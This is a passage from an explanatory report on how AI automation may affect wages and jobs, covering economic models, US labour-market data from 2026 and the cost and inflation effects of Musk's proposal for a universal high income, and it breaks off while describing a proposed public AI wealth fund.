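The pace of automation matters even if some tasks always remain for people. With Korinek and Suh's settings, pay collapses in the long run if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by more than about 18% a year. Pay grows fastest when that share shrinks by about 9% a year, which gives machinery time to accumulate.

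These results could change a great deal if AI also speeds up invention. *A* would then rise, and even people who earn no more than a machine could become richer. Scarce land and minerals could have the opposite effect. When Korinek and Suh assumed that such resources account for 10% of output, pay peaked after about ten years even in their slowest scenario. They expect AI to speed up invention and fixed resources to become a limit eventually, but they did not combine the two in one model, so we can't tell from their work which would matter more in 2040.

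### Pay tied to the price of computing

In a more hopeful account, *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can do all valuable work, including physical work through machines it controls, and that the supply of computing keeps growing. People can still earn wages in this world because computing is never free. When a person does a job, the computing that AI would have used for it is available for something else, and Restrepo concludes that pay settles at the value of that computing.

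When machines can do all the work that growth depends on, output in the simplest case is

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the amount of computing, *H* is the amount it would take to replace all human workers, and *A* is what one unit of computing produces. Before, people and machines needed each other, so better machines made workers more productive. Now the economy simply adds their contributions together. More computing raises output without raising anyone's pay.

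The labour share, the part of national income that people earn by working, is *H*/(*Q* + *H*). If *H* and *Q* are both 100 units, workers receive half of all income. If *Q* grows to 9,900, they receive 1%, although each worker earns the same amount as before. In Restrepo's model the share keeps falling towards zero, and nearly all income goes to the owners of computing.

Some work might stay with people indefinitely. Restrepo calls work supplementary if the economy can keep growing without more of it, and suggests that crafts, hospitality, design and academic economics may belong in this group. Companies may leave such work to people because they prefer to use their computing for energy or science. Fortune (2026) summarised this as most human work not being important enough to replace. But this work would not pay high wages, because someone would automate it if people began to earn more than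 the cost of the computing that could replace them.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. By these estimates, today's computers could replace only 1,000 to 100,000 people, so human work would remain valuable long after AI could do all of it. However, the brain is a poor guide to how much computing a job requires. By the same estimates, the laptop that replaced the building full of bank clerks in Musk's example had far less computing power than one clerk's brain. If other jobs turn out to be as easy for machines as arithmetic was, human work will be worth only the tiny amount of computing needed to replace it.

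Restrepo also proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. Otherwise some of them could move to a place without AI, work in the old way and earn their old wages. The proof covers total pay, so some people could still earn less. It also assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. But people in a place without AI would also need land, and companies building data centres might outbid them for it.

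Even without that problem, the guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the economy Restrepo uses for comparison has no computing at all. Korinek and Suh's model has a similar minimum, since pay after full automation equals what people would earn with no machinery. With their settings, that is the 36 in the table. In *Discussion*, their reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make the same objection. They argue that the step that matters is from today's partly automated economy to a fully automated one, and that it is unclear whether workers would gain from it. They add that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

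Thompson and colleagues do think the change could take a long time. They cite a study of computer vision which estimated that, for many tasks AI could already do, using people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also note that the best AI scored only 16% on ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle test on which people averaged 62%. That score is weaker evidence now, given how well GPT-6 Astra did on the test's successor about a year later.

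### Comparative advantage

Smith makes the best-known case that people could still have well-paid jobs if AI were better at everything. It rests on comparative advantage, the principle that people should do whatever they are least bad at relative to the alternatives. A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one because typing would take time away from deals.

In Smith's example, an AI can use a certain amount of computing to produce $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for an hour, while a human doctor produces $200. The same computing could produce $2,000 if the AI did electrical engineering instead. The two produce the most value, $2,200, when the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, even though the AI is five times better at medicine.

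This is sound as long as computing is scarce, but the doctor's pay depends on the price of computing. Suppose five appointments with the human are worth as much as one with the AI. The doctor can then charge at most a fifth of what the computing costs to rent. At a rent of $2,000, that limit is $400, so the doctor can charge the full $200. If the rent fell to $50, the doctor could charge at most $10. Comparative advantage would still hold, and the doctor would still have useful work to do.

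Smith replies that computing will not become cheap in this sense, however much of it there is, because a richer society will keep finding more valuable uses for it. Restrepo finds instead that when a shortage of computing limits automation, the value of each extra unit falls as the supply grows, then settles at a fixed level. Restrepo's argument is more convincing, because when more computing makes a society richer, the supply of computing has grown along with the demand for it. Human jobs would survive in his model too, but their pay would not rise with the economy.

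Barnett thinks pay could fall much further. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, starts from a standard formula for output,

*Y* = *AL*ᵃ*K*ᵇ,

where *L* is labour and *K* is physical capital such as factories and roads. Pay is what one more worker adds to output, *aAL*ᵃ⁻¹*K*ᵇ. AI that can replace people in every job acts like an enormous increase in *L*. Because *a* is less than 1, this lowers pay unless capital or technology keeps up.

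Suppose *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.3, with land accounting for the rest. If AI multiplied the labour supply by ten and nothing else changed, wages would fall by 60%. If capital also grew tenfold, wages would fall by only 21%, because land would still be scarce, and a 26% improvement in technology would offset that fall. AI researchers might well deliver such an improvement over a decade or two. Barnett expects technology to support wages for many years but thinks inventors will eventually approach physical limits. His guess, which does not come from the formula, is that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100.

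Lower wages would matter less if prices fell as much, but land would stay scarce, and data centres and robot factories would compete with people for land and energy. Someone could then earn enough to buy plenty of new clothes but not enough to rent a room.

The decline of horses shows that workers can fare badly even when they are still useful. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. They could still pull carts, but the land, feed and human care they needed were worth more in other uses. Smith accepts that this could happen to people, and favours limits on the land and energy that data centres can use. Unlike horses, people can protect themselves by voting for such limits.

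### Work people want done by people

The wage ceiling doesn't apply to work that customers won't accept from a machine at any price. Thompson and colleagues argue that some human work has no equivalent in computing, and they give the example of athletes, whose struggle is part of what people pay for. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic" for jobs that society chooses to keep human, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers.

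The economist Alex Imas expects many more jobs of this kind. In *What will be scarce?*, he predicts that workers will move into a "relational sector", where the person providing a service is part of its value, much as 40% of American workers once moved from farms to factories and offices. His experiments give this some support. In one, people would pay about twice as much for an identical product after learning that a random group would be unable to buy it. In another, this premium shrank sharply if AI had helped make the product, because people assumed that AI could easily make more, according to Fortune (2026). But exclusive products are a special case, since exclusivity matters little for ordinary services such as plumbing.

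Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 people about 940 occupations. Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* reports that Americans accepted automation in about 30% of the occupations with AI as it stands today, and in 58% if AI were better and cheaper than a person. In the other 42%, better performance was not enough. Objections about performance fade as technology improves, but objections of principle persist, according to the abstract reproduced in Market Design's *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026).

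This does not mean that 42% of jobs are safe, because the survey gives rare and common occupations equal weight, and people who objected to an AI nurse did not have to pay a human nurse's wages. Attitudes may also change with experience. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people who had already used AI for a task preferred more automation of it, as did people who expected to save money. People who liked automation may have been the first to try it, but familiarity made many people comfortable with cash machines and online dating.

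Restrepo doubts that people would keep this preference if AI did the work much better. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". Korinek and Suh similarly suggest that if AI judges were clearly fairer, it would be hard to defend letting tired human judges send people to prison. They add that a robot priest might become impossible to tell from a human one, perhaps by making a few deliberate mistakes.

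The law can keep a person in the job regardless of what customers want. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) points to rules that require a licensed professional to take responsibility for work done with AI. These rules may not protect many jobs, since one engineer could sign hundreds of AI-made designs a week.

A government could go further and hold back automation itself. Korinek and Suh simulated a government that starts doing this in the 14th year of their 20-year scenario. Wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but it eventually loses almost all of the output that full automation would have added, and that output was supposed to make wages unnecessary.

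Few people work in the jobs that most obviously need a human. Clergy, judges, full-time politicians and professional athletes together make up less than 1% of the roughly 160 million workers in the United States. Nurses, schoolteachers, childcare workers and home care aides number around 12 million, which is still less than 8%, and Musk expects robots to do much of their work too.

These occupations could grow. American schools have about 50 million pupils, so one teacher for every five would mean 10 million teachers, around three times as many as now. A richer society could afford to pay them. If people earn about 60% of national income by working, and output rose tenfold, spending 6% of the new income on human services would match today's total pay. Everyone could then earn today's average wage from work that machines could do but customers preferred to leave to people.

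Keeping everyone employed would require enough customers with money. If nearly all income went to a small group of owners, they would have to hire most of the population as tutors, nurses, musicians and companions. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that people still keep horses for pleasure, but far fewer horses than before the car, and that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one.

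A strong preference for human care also does not guarantee good pay for carers. Families already want a person to look after their parents, yet home care is among the lowest-paid work in the United States. *Human-Provenance Verification* warns that AI may make human care more valuable without passing the gain on to the women, migrants and low-paid workers who do most of it. An agency could charge extra for a human carer and keep the extra money, especially if millions of former office workers were applying for care jobs.

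## What has happened to jobs so far

In November 2026, four years after the release of ChatGPT, 4.0% of the American labour force was unemployed. That rate is low by historical standards, and it would probably be higher if machines were already replacing people on a large scale. But employers have almost stopped adding jobs. Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and the government cut its job estimates for September and October by 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

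The two figures come from separate monthly surveys described in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The household survey covers who is working and who is looking for work, and the employer survey covers jobs, hours and pay. A person without a job counts as unemployed only if they are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks. The employer survey has a margin of error of more than 100,000 jobs, so a fall of 6,000 is effectively no change.

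Unemployment fell in November partly because people left the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000 that month and by 1 million over the year. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, quotes an economist who called the jobs report "awesomely strong", arguing that nearly everyone who wants a job has one. That is doubtful because hourly wages rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, and employers desperate for workers would probably have offered more.

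Companies are hiring cautiously but keeping the workers they have. Goldman Sachs expects this to continue for another year, as Lichtenberg reported in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026).

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

From May 2023 through October 2026, companies announced 208,000 layoffs that they attributed to AI, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). A similar count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas had reached 214,218 by the end of November, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Without November, Challenger's count is about 193,000, fairly close to Goldman's.

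These numbers are small next to ordinary turnover. Employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million people in September, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September* (2026). At that rate, 208,000 layoffs would take about four days, although the 1.6 million also includes people whose seasonal jobs ended or who were fired for poor work. The table also uses the October hiring figure from Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026).

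| Measure | Jobs in a month |
|---|---|
| All hires, October 2026 | 5.4 million |
| All layoffs and discharges, September 2026 | 1.6 million |
| Announced cuts attributed to AI, May 2026 (the record) | 38,579 |
| Announced cuts attributed to AI, October 2026 | 1,265 |
| Announced cuts attributed to AI, November 2026 | 20,992 |
| Goldman's count, average from May 2023 to October 2026 | about 5,000 |

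The monthly totals of job cuts attributed to AI fell between May and October and rose again in November. They swing because they depend on when a few large employers make announcements, not because of sudden changes in what AI can do. Blumenfeld (2026) reports in *Challenger Report* that employers announced a total of 75,321 job cuts in November and attributed 28% of them to AI. This time the companies naming AI included insurers and consumer goods makers as well as technology firms, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). An announcement can also describe cuts that will take years. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to use automation to shrink its supply-chain workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

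A company may exaggerate AI's part in its layoffs. If sales are falling, "we are adopting AI" sounds better to investors than "customers are leaving". The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) argues that employers have used the story of AI destroying jobs to justify layoffs. A company can also truthfully cite AI as the reason for layoffs even if AI hasn't replaced any workers. Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas said in April that the money for jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was doing the work. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a sensible test from Challenger's firm and the labour-data company Lightcast: an employer's plan should name the work AI changes.

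But the count also misses jobs that disappear without a layoff. If 10% of a company's staff leave each year and it replaces none of them, it will be 27% smaller after three years without announcing any layoffs. The count leaves out freelancers too, such as an illustrator whose clients stop sending work.

Goldman used a model to estimate that, as of June, AI was reducing employment in affected industries by a net 11,000 or so jobs a month. That is tiny compared with 5.4 million hires, but the American economy had gained an average of only 31,000 jobs a month in the year before August. If Goldman is right, job growth would have been about a third higher without AI. In August, the bank still described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). It names marketing, graphic design,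 customer service and some technology jobs.

AI has also created work, most visibly in construction. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs higher than if it had followed the general trend in construction since 2022, up from 212,000 in June. Subtracting the 208,000 layoffs from this estimate would not give AI's net effect on jobs, because the layoffs figure is a total of announcements over three and a half years, while Goldman's estimate compares current employment with an estimated trend. Few laid-off graphic designers could do the construction jobs, most of which will end when the data centres are finished.

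### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI is reducing employment concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The data cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. The paper sorts occupations into five equal groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models, using ratings made with GPT-4.

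Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by 6%.

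Employers created the gap mainly by hiring fewer beginners. Since 2022, young people in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them, as have other workers. The decline in employment is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising in those where people use it more as an assistant. This pattern is consistent with AI taking over simple tasks that companies used to give new employees.

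According to Fortune (2026), critics have proposed other causes, including higher interest rates, overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic, and remote work. Interest rates look like a weak explanation. The gap between the occupations most and least exposed to AI stays at about 18 percentage points after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to rates, and it kept widening long after rates peaked. The gap also remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded.

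A more serious objection is that exposed occupations employ more graduates, whose job market may have weakened for reasons other than AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for each occupation's share of graduates, the 18-point gap falls to 9 points. It falls to 8 when they also allow for interest rates and remote work, with a standard error of nearly 6, so the remaining gap could be due to chance. But they point out that AI may particularly harm graduates' job prospects, because language models are good at the textbook knowledge that new graduates bring to a job. In that case, allowing for education would remove part of the effect they want to measure.

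The exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the researchers' summary of the study, says they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused. AI probably explains some of it, since the age pattern and the pattern of use are hard to explain otherwise, but its share could easily be half or less.

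The Roosevelt Institute offers a simpler explanation, that young people are having trouble finding work across the economy. It found a sharp slowdown in seasonal hiring of teenagers, even in parts of the economy that AI hardly affects. A general slowdown could also hurt graduates more than others, since many look for their first full-time job at 22 or later. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree.

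*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compares graduates by what they studied. For those whose subjects were most exposed to AI, the share who found work soon after graduating fell by 5 percentage points, and their initial earnings fell by 13%. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying sectors, which may be why Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little change in base pay. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a shop instead doesn't lower the pay of programmers.

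Ahn and Carollo (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* that since language models arrived, workers highly exposed to AI have become less likely than others to find a new job or switch employers. They have also become more likely to change what they do within the same job.

### The mix of occupations

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, looks for an effect across the whole economy. If AI were eliminating office jobs on a large scale, a smaller share of Americans would work in them. The Budget Lab measures how far the mix of occupations has moved since November 2022 with

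*D* = ½ (|*s*₁ − *s*₁⁰| + |*s*₂ − *s*₂⁰| + … + |*s*ₙ − *s*ₙ⁰|),

where *s*₁⁰ is the first occupation's share of all workers at the start and *s*₁ is its share now. If 2% of all workers move from offices to building sites and nothing else changes, *D* is 2%. Its researchers compare the result with the same number of months after computers and the internet began to spread.

Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* covers the first 33 months. It reports that the mix of jobs had changed only slightly faster than in those earlier periods, and that the faster change began before ChatGPT. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed about the same. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Budget Lab's update of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment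 or unemployment.

The main objection is that this method can't detect small effects. The researchers acknowledge this, comparing it to an alarm that would detect a burning house but might miss a fire on the stove. In the ADP sample, people aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of workers, and 57% of them had exposed jobs in 2022. Even if AI caused the entire 19% shortfall, that shortfall would equal little more than 1% of all jobs at most. If companies hired older people for some of the work, the mix of occupations would change even less. The Yale and Stanford results can therefore both be right.

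The Yale result is harder to reconcile with Goldman's finding that industries which use more AI have weaker job growth and higher unemployment. The two groups may measure AI use differently, or divide the economy into broader or narrower categories. If only one method detects an effect, the effect probably isn't very large yet. Recent vacancies don't suggest a collapse in office work either. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that finance and professional services, both vulnerable to AI, led the increase in job openings in October.

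The effects may be small partly because most employers still don't use AI. According to Census Bureau business survey figures in Goldman's December update, 25.0% of American workplaces used AI, as did more than 60% of those in computing and publishing. Another 28.2% expected to use it within six months.

### Evidence from other countries

In the International Labour Organization's *Generative AI and Jobs* (2025), Paweł Gmyrek, Janine Berg and colleagues estimated how many jobs AI could affect worldwide. They asked workers and experts how far AI could automate a sample from a list of nearly 30,000 tasks, then used a language model to extend the scores to the rest. They concluded that one in four workers has an occupation with some exposure, but only 3.3% are in the most exposed category, which consists largely of clerical jobs. The share with some exposure is 34% in rich countries and 11%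 in poor ones. Women are about twice as likely as men to be in the top category because they do more of the world's clerical work.

These figures can't show whether anyone has lost a job. The study compares occupations, not employment before and after AI, so a clerk counts as exposed even if the office has no computers. The scores also date from a time when AI mostly answered questions, so they likely understate what agents that operate a computer can do.

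In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard asked 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces about their use of chatbots, then linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers who adopted the tools with similar workers who did not, and found no significant effect on wages or hours in 2023 and 2024 (Digital Applied, 2026). The records make this finding more reliable than a survey of opinions. But the results predate today's AI agents, and comparing people who have jobs misses beginners whom employers never hired. In Britain, the economist Bouke Klein Teeselink studied whole firms and found that those whose staff were more exposed to AI cut employment, mainly in junior positions.

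Employers report little change. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% said AI had not affected employment at their firm in the previous three years. On average, they expected it to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three. Executives may be bad at predicting this, but a 0.7% cut would be far from making jobs optional.

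### How optional work would show up

If American unemployment doubled to 8% without a recession, that would be strong evidence that machines were replacing people, but not that people could afford to stop working. Someone who lived comfortably on payments from robot owners and didn't want a job would not count as unemployed, so the unemployment rate could be close to zero in a world where work was optional.

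In a post on X on 17 April 2026, Musk called a federal universal high income "the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI", according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on AI and robots*. No such payment exists, so people who lose their jobs today need new ones. Goldman found that displaced workers take about five weeks longer to find a job and that those aged 35 and over are hit hardest, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*. However, older workers have been more likely than beginners to keep their jobs.

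The American labour force shrank by a million people over the past year, but this does not by itself support Musk's prediction, because an ageing population and lower immigration would shrink it even if nobody had become richer. In August, 5.7 million people outside the labour force wanted a job, and 441,000 of them had stopped looking because they believed there was none for them.

Hours worked would be a better sign, because if people needed wages less, many would work shorter weeks before giving up their jobs. The average working week in American companies was 34.4 hours in November, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), about the same as when ChatGPT came out. A fall would support Musk's prediction only if workers chose it. In August, 4.4 million Americans worked part time because their employer had cut their hours or they couldn't find a full-time job.

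The labour share, the portion of income that goes to workers, would also have to fall if machines did most of the work. In American business it was about 54% in late 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947, but much of the decline happened before companies used generative AI. A low labour share doesn't show how widely the income that goes to owners is spread.

The most direct test of Musk's prediction is the real income of adults below retirement age who have neither their own wages nor a partner's. For jobs to be optional, that income would have to be enough to live well on. American unemployment benefits fall far short of that. In most states they last at most 26 weeks and usually replace less than half of a worker's former pay.

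Americans quit 3.4 million jobs in September, but that figure mostly reflects people changing employers, and it tends to rise when jobs are easy to find. A nurse who moves to a hospital that pays more counts as one quit, and so does a nurse who can afford never to work again. To find out how many people quit because they no longer needed to work, statisticians would have to follow them afterward and ask whether they had looked for another job, whether they wanted one, and what they were living on.

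## How everyone could be given a high income

Musk says people without jobs would live on money from the government. In his X post of 17 April 2026, he called for "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" (The Washington Times, 2026). In June he wrote that it would be better "to send money directly to the people from the Treasury", according to *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy* (Mullick, 2026). In July, when The Economist's editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked him what people who lost their jobs would live on, he again said that the Treasury should "issue people checks" (transcript of *The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, The Economist, 2026).

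Musk told Peter Diamandis, who heads the XPrize Foundation, that the government would basically just issue money to people. He said prices would still fall, because AI and robots would make so much that "they'll run out of things to do for humans". Diamandis posted a video clip of that last remark on 11 June, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’*. The clip probably comes from their talk at the Abundance Summit, which LongPort dates to 11 March.

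Musk has not said how much each person would get, when the payments would begin or who would pay for them. *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington* (Barrington, 2026) adds that he has not said who would be eligible.

### What it would cost

If a high income means $100,000 a year, giving one to all 340 million Americans, children included, would cost $34 trillion a year. The whole American economy produces about $31 trillion. By Barrington's figure, the federal government spent $7 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year. Even if it closed every programme and divided that money equally, each person would get about $20,600.

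Sanjeev Sanyal, a former principal economic adviser to India's finance ministry, said Musk's plan "will bankrupt any government that attempts it", the Miami Herald reported. He is right about any government today, but the plan depends on a much larger economy. For the payments to take a quarter of national output, the US economy would have to reach $136 trillion in today's prices, or about 4.4 times its present size. That would take 75 years at 2% growth a year, roughly the usual American rate, or 13 years at 12%, the rate that would multiply output by ten in 20 years.

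Work could become optional long before everyone had a high income. Paying everyone in the United States $40,000 a year would cost $13.6 trillion annually, or a quarter of output once the economy reached $54 trillion. Even at 2% growth, the economy would reach that size in less than 30 years. A family of four would receive $160,000 a year, which most Americans would consider enough to live well on.

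Musk also promises abundance to the whole world, which would require the world to produce several times as much as it does now. But there is no world treasury to send people the money. The companies that make robots and AI are mostly American and Chinese, and a farmer in Malawi has no vote in either country on whether to tax them. Rich countries now give well under 1% of their national income in foreign aid.

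### Whether the payments would cause inflation

Musk's claim about inflation is easiest to test with an identity that economists use to relate money to prices:

*MV* = *PY*.

In the equation *MV* = *PY*, *M* is the amount of money, *V* is how many times a year the average dollar pays for newly made goods and services, *P* is the price level and *Y* is the amount produced. If *V* stays the same and both money and output grow tenfold, prices don't change. If output grows faster than money, prices fall. Musk told The Economist that inflation is simply the ratio of money to goods and services, which is the same idea without *V*. Widerquist (2026), in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, calls Musk's prediction possible but "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking".

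The main problem is timing, because robots that a factory might build in 2040 could not produce goods for people to buy in 2027. Americans hold about $23 trillion in cash, bank deposits and similar accounts. If the government created $34 trillion to make one year's payments, there would be two and a half times as much money. Even if output rose by 10% that year, prices would more than double unless people spent the money more slowly.

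People may spend the money more slowly at first. In 2020 and 2021 the American government sent most adults up to $3,200 in three payments, and the money supply grew by about 40% in two years. Many people saved much of the money, so *V*, the rate at which money is spent, dropped and prices barely rose for a year. Inflation then climbed to 9.1% in June 2022. Shortages and expensive energy caused part of that, but the result is not encouraging for payments more than 30 times as large.

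Payments that only replace lost wages seem safer. Brown (2026) argues in *The Abundance Paradigm* that they are essential, because machines don't buy food or clothes and somebody has to be able to buy what they make. Suppose that companies replace workers who earned $1 trillion a year and that output stays the same. Paying those workers $1 trillion a year lets them keep buying what they bought before. But the companies have also saved $1 trillion in wages. If their owners spend or invest that money, buyers have an extra $1 trillion to spend on the same output. The government can avoid this by taxing the companies' gain to fund the payments, but Musk's version leaves out taxes.

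If *V* is constant, *M* can grow at the same rate as output, *g*, without raising prices. The government could therefore hand out up to *g* × *M* in new money each year. The table starts from today's *M* of $23 trillion.

| Growth of output | New money a year | Per American |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.46 trillion | $1,350 |
| 12% | $2.8 trillion | $8,100 |
| 26% | $6 trillion | $17,600 |

These figures are generous, because they leave no room for the new money that banks create when they make loans.

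The safe amount grows with the economy. If output and the money supply were both ten times as large as now, 12% growth would allow payments of about $81,000 a person. Musk's scheme could therefore come close to working in a country that was ten times as rich and still growing very fast. If growth fell to 2%, the safe payment would drop to $13,500, and the government would have to raise the rest through taxes. Until the country is that rich, new money can pay for only a small part of a high income.

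### Musk's argument about the national debt

Musk has also promised that AI and robots will solve the US government's debt problem. In 2025 he ran the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting office. Stan reports that Musk now says of the debt, "We're not gonna solve it by trying to save our way there". In February 2025 Trump considered giving Americans a fifth of DOGE's savings, but the proposal never became law. Barrington notes that it could have paid each taxpaying household $5,000, but only if DOGE had saved $2 trillion.

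The argument about growth is partly right. The federal debt is roughly $40 trillion, or about 130% of a year's output. If output rose tenfold and prices didn't change, the same debt would be about 13% of output, and the government could easily pay it off from much higher tax receipts.

But Musk also predicts "significant deflation", because he thinks the money supply can't grow as fast as output, according to Fortune (2025). If *M* and *V* don't change, *PY* can't change either. A tenfold rise in output would cut prices by 90% and leave the economy at $31 trillion a year. Tax receipts in dollars would stay about the same, and the debt would still be 130% of output. Fortune (2026) warns that deflation would increase the debt in real terms, since the government would have to repay it in dollars that buy more. Growth will shrink the debt relative to output only if the money supply grows too.

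The money supply could probably also keep up with output. Musk himself told The Economist that creating money now means changing a database. A central bank can do that quickly, so lasting deflation would be a policy failure.

Under present law, the Treasury can't create money. It has to raise what it spends through taxes or borrowing, and Congress has to authorise the spending. Borrowing $34 trillion for the first year of payments would nearly double the national debt, which is a problem Musk wants to solve.

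### Taxes on profits, wealth and AI

A robot's owner owns what the robot makes. When Diamandis asked about becoming a trillionaire, Musk answered that the figure "just represents some percentage ownership in companies that I built". His fortune was about $1.1 trillion in June, according to Rogelberg. If the government took all of it and managed to sell the shares at that price, each American would get a single payment of about $3,200. To pay people every year, the government would need a share of what owners in general earn each year.

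American workers receive a little over half of business income. If the same is true of the whole economy, about $14 trillion a year goes to owners, and even taxing all of it would not pay for a high income for everyone now. A high income looks much more feasible in the $136 trillion economy. If workers earned only 10% of income there, owners would receive about $122 trillion, and the payments would take 28% of that. If the government also kept spending the same share of output on everything else as it does now, it would need about 48% of output in total, before state and local taxes. That is slightly more than France collects today.

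To pay everyone a high income, the government would have to change what it taxes. Income tax and payroll taxes bring in more than four fifths of federal revenue, and most of that comes from wages. If machines replaced most workers, tax receipts would collapse just as millions of people needed payments.

Senator Elizabeth Warren wants to begin this change now. In *Warren for TIME* (2026), an article her office published, she points out that companies pay payroll tax when they employ a person but get tax breaks when they buy equipment. She proposes higher taxes on corporations and capital gains, a wealth tax, and a tax on the energy that AI data centres use, with the largest centres paying the most.

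Warren would spend the money on health care, education, unemployment insurance and a guaranteed job for everyone. She doesn't propose a universal income. Even if Congress adopted her whole plan, work would not become optional, because people would still have to work for their living.

The energy tax could not pay for much by itself. Suppose American data centres use 300 billion kilowatt-hours a year and pay a tax of 5 cents on each, which would add about a third to an ordinary electricity price. That would raise $15 billion a year, or $44 a person. Fortune (2026) describes similar ideas from other politicians, including a bill to tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, and Senator Ron Wyden's proposal for an excise tax on data centres, with some of the money going to displaced workers. Tokens and electricity are simple to tax because they are easy to measure. But a token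 in a joke would be taxed the same as a token in a drug design, and companies would find ways to use fewer tokens. A tax on profits falls on the money people make from AI, although companies can hide profits abroad more easily than they can hide data centres.

Britain's investment minister, Jason Stockwood, has proposed something much smaller than Musk's plan. He told the Financial Times that the country would need to "soft-land those industries that go away" with "some sort of UBI" and lifelong retraining, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional*. He had earlier suggested taxing technology companies to pay for it. Stockwood assumes that there will be other work for people whose industries disappear, and that they will need support while they train for it.

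The economist Ioana Marinescu told Rogelberg that taxing the companies that benefit from AI would also slow its adoption and give workers more time to find new jobs. But slower adoption would delay the growth that is supposed to pay for a high income later.

Musk did not agree when The Economist asked whether he should pay more tax to fund such programmes. He said he had already paid more tax than anyone in history and expected to pay "many trillions" more. He said he pays about 45% on his stock options and the state will take about 45% of what is left when he dies, leaving his heirs with around 30%. But American income tax doesn't apply to gains on shares that an owner never sells, which is how most of his fortune has grown and why Warren wants to tax wealth itself. Musk added that once money stops mattering, taxes will too. That may be true, but people would need an income long before then.

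### A public share in the machines

The government could make everyone a part owner of AI companies instead of taxing the owners every year. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to do this on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in their own shares, and put the shares in a public fund. His office estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could block company decisions they thought harmful to the public.

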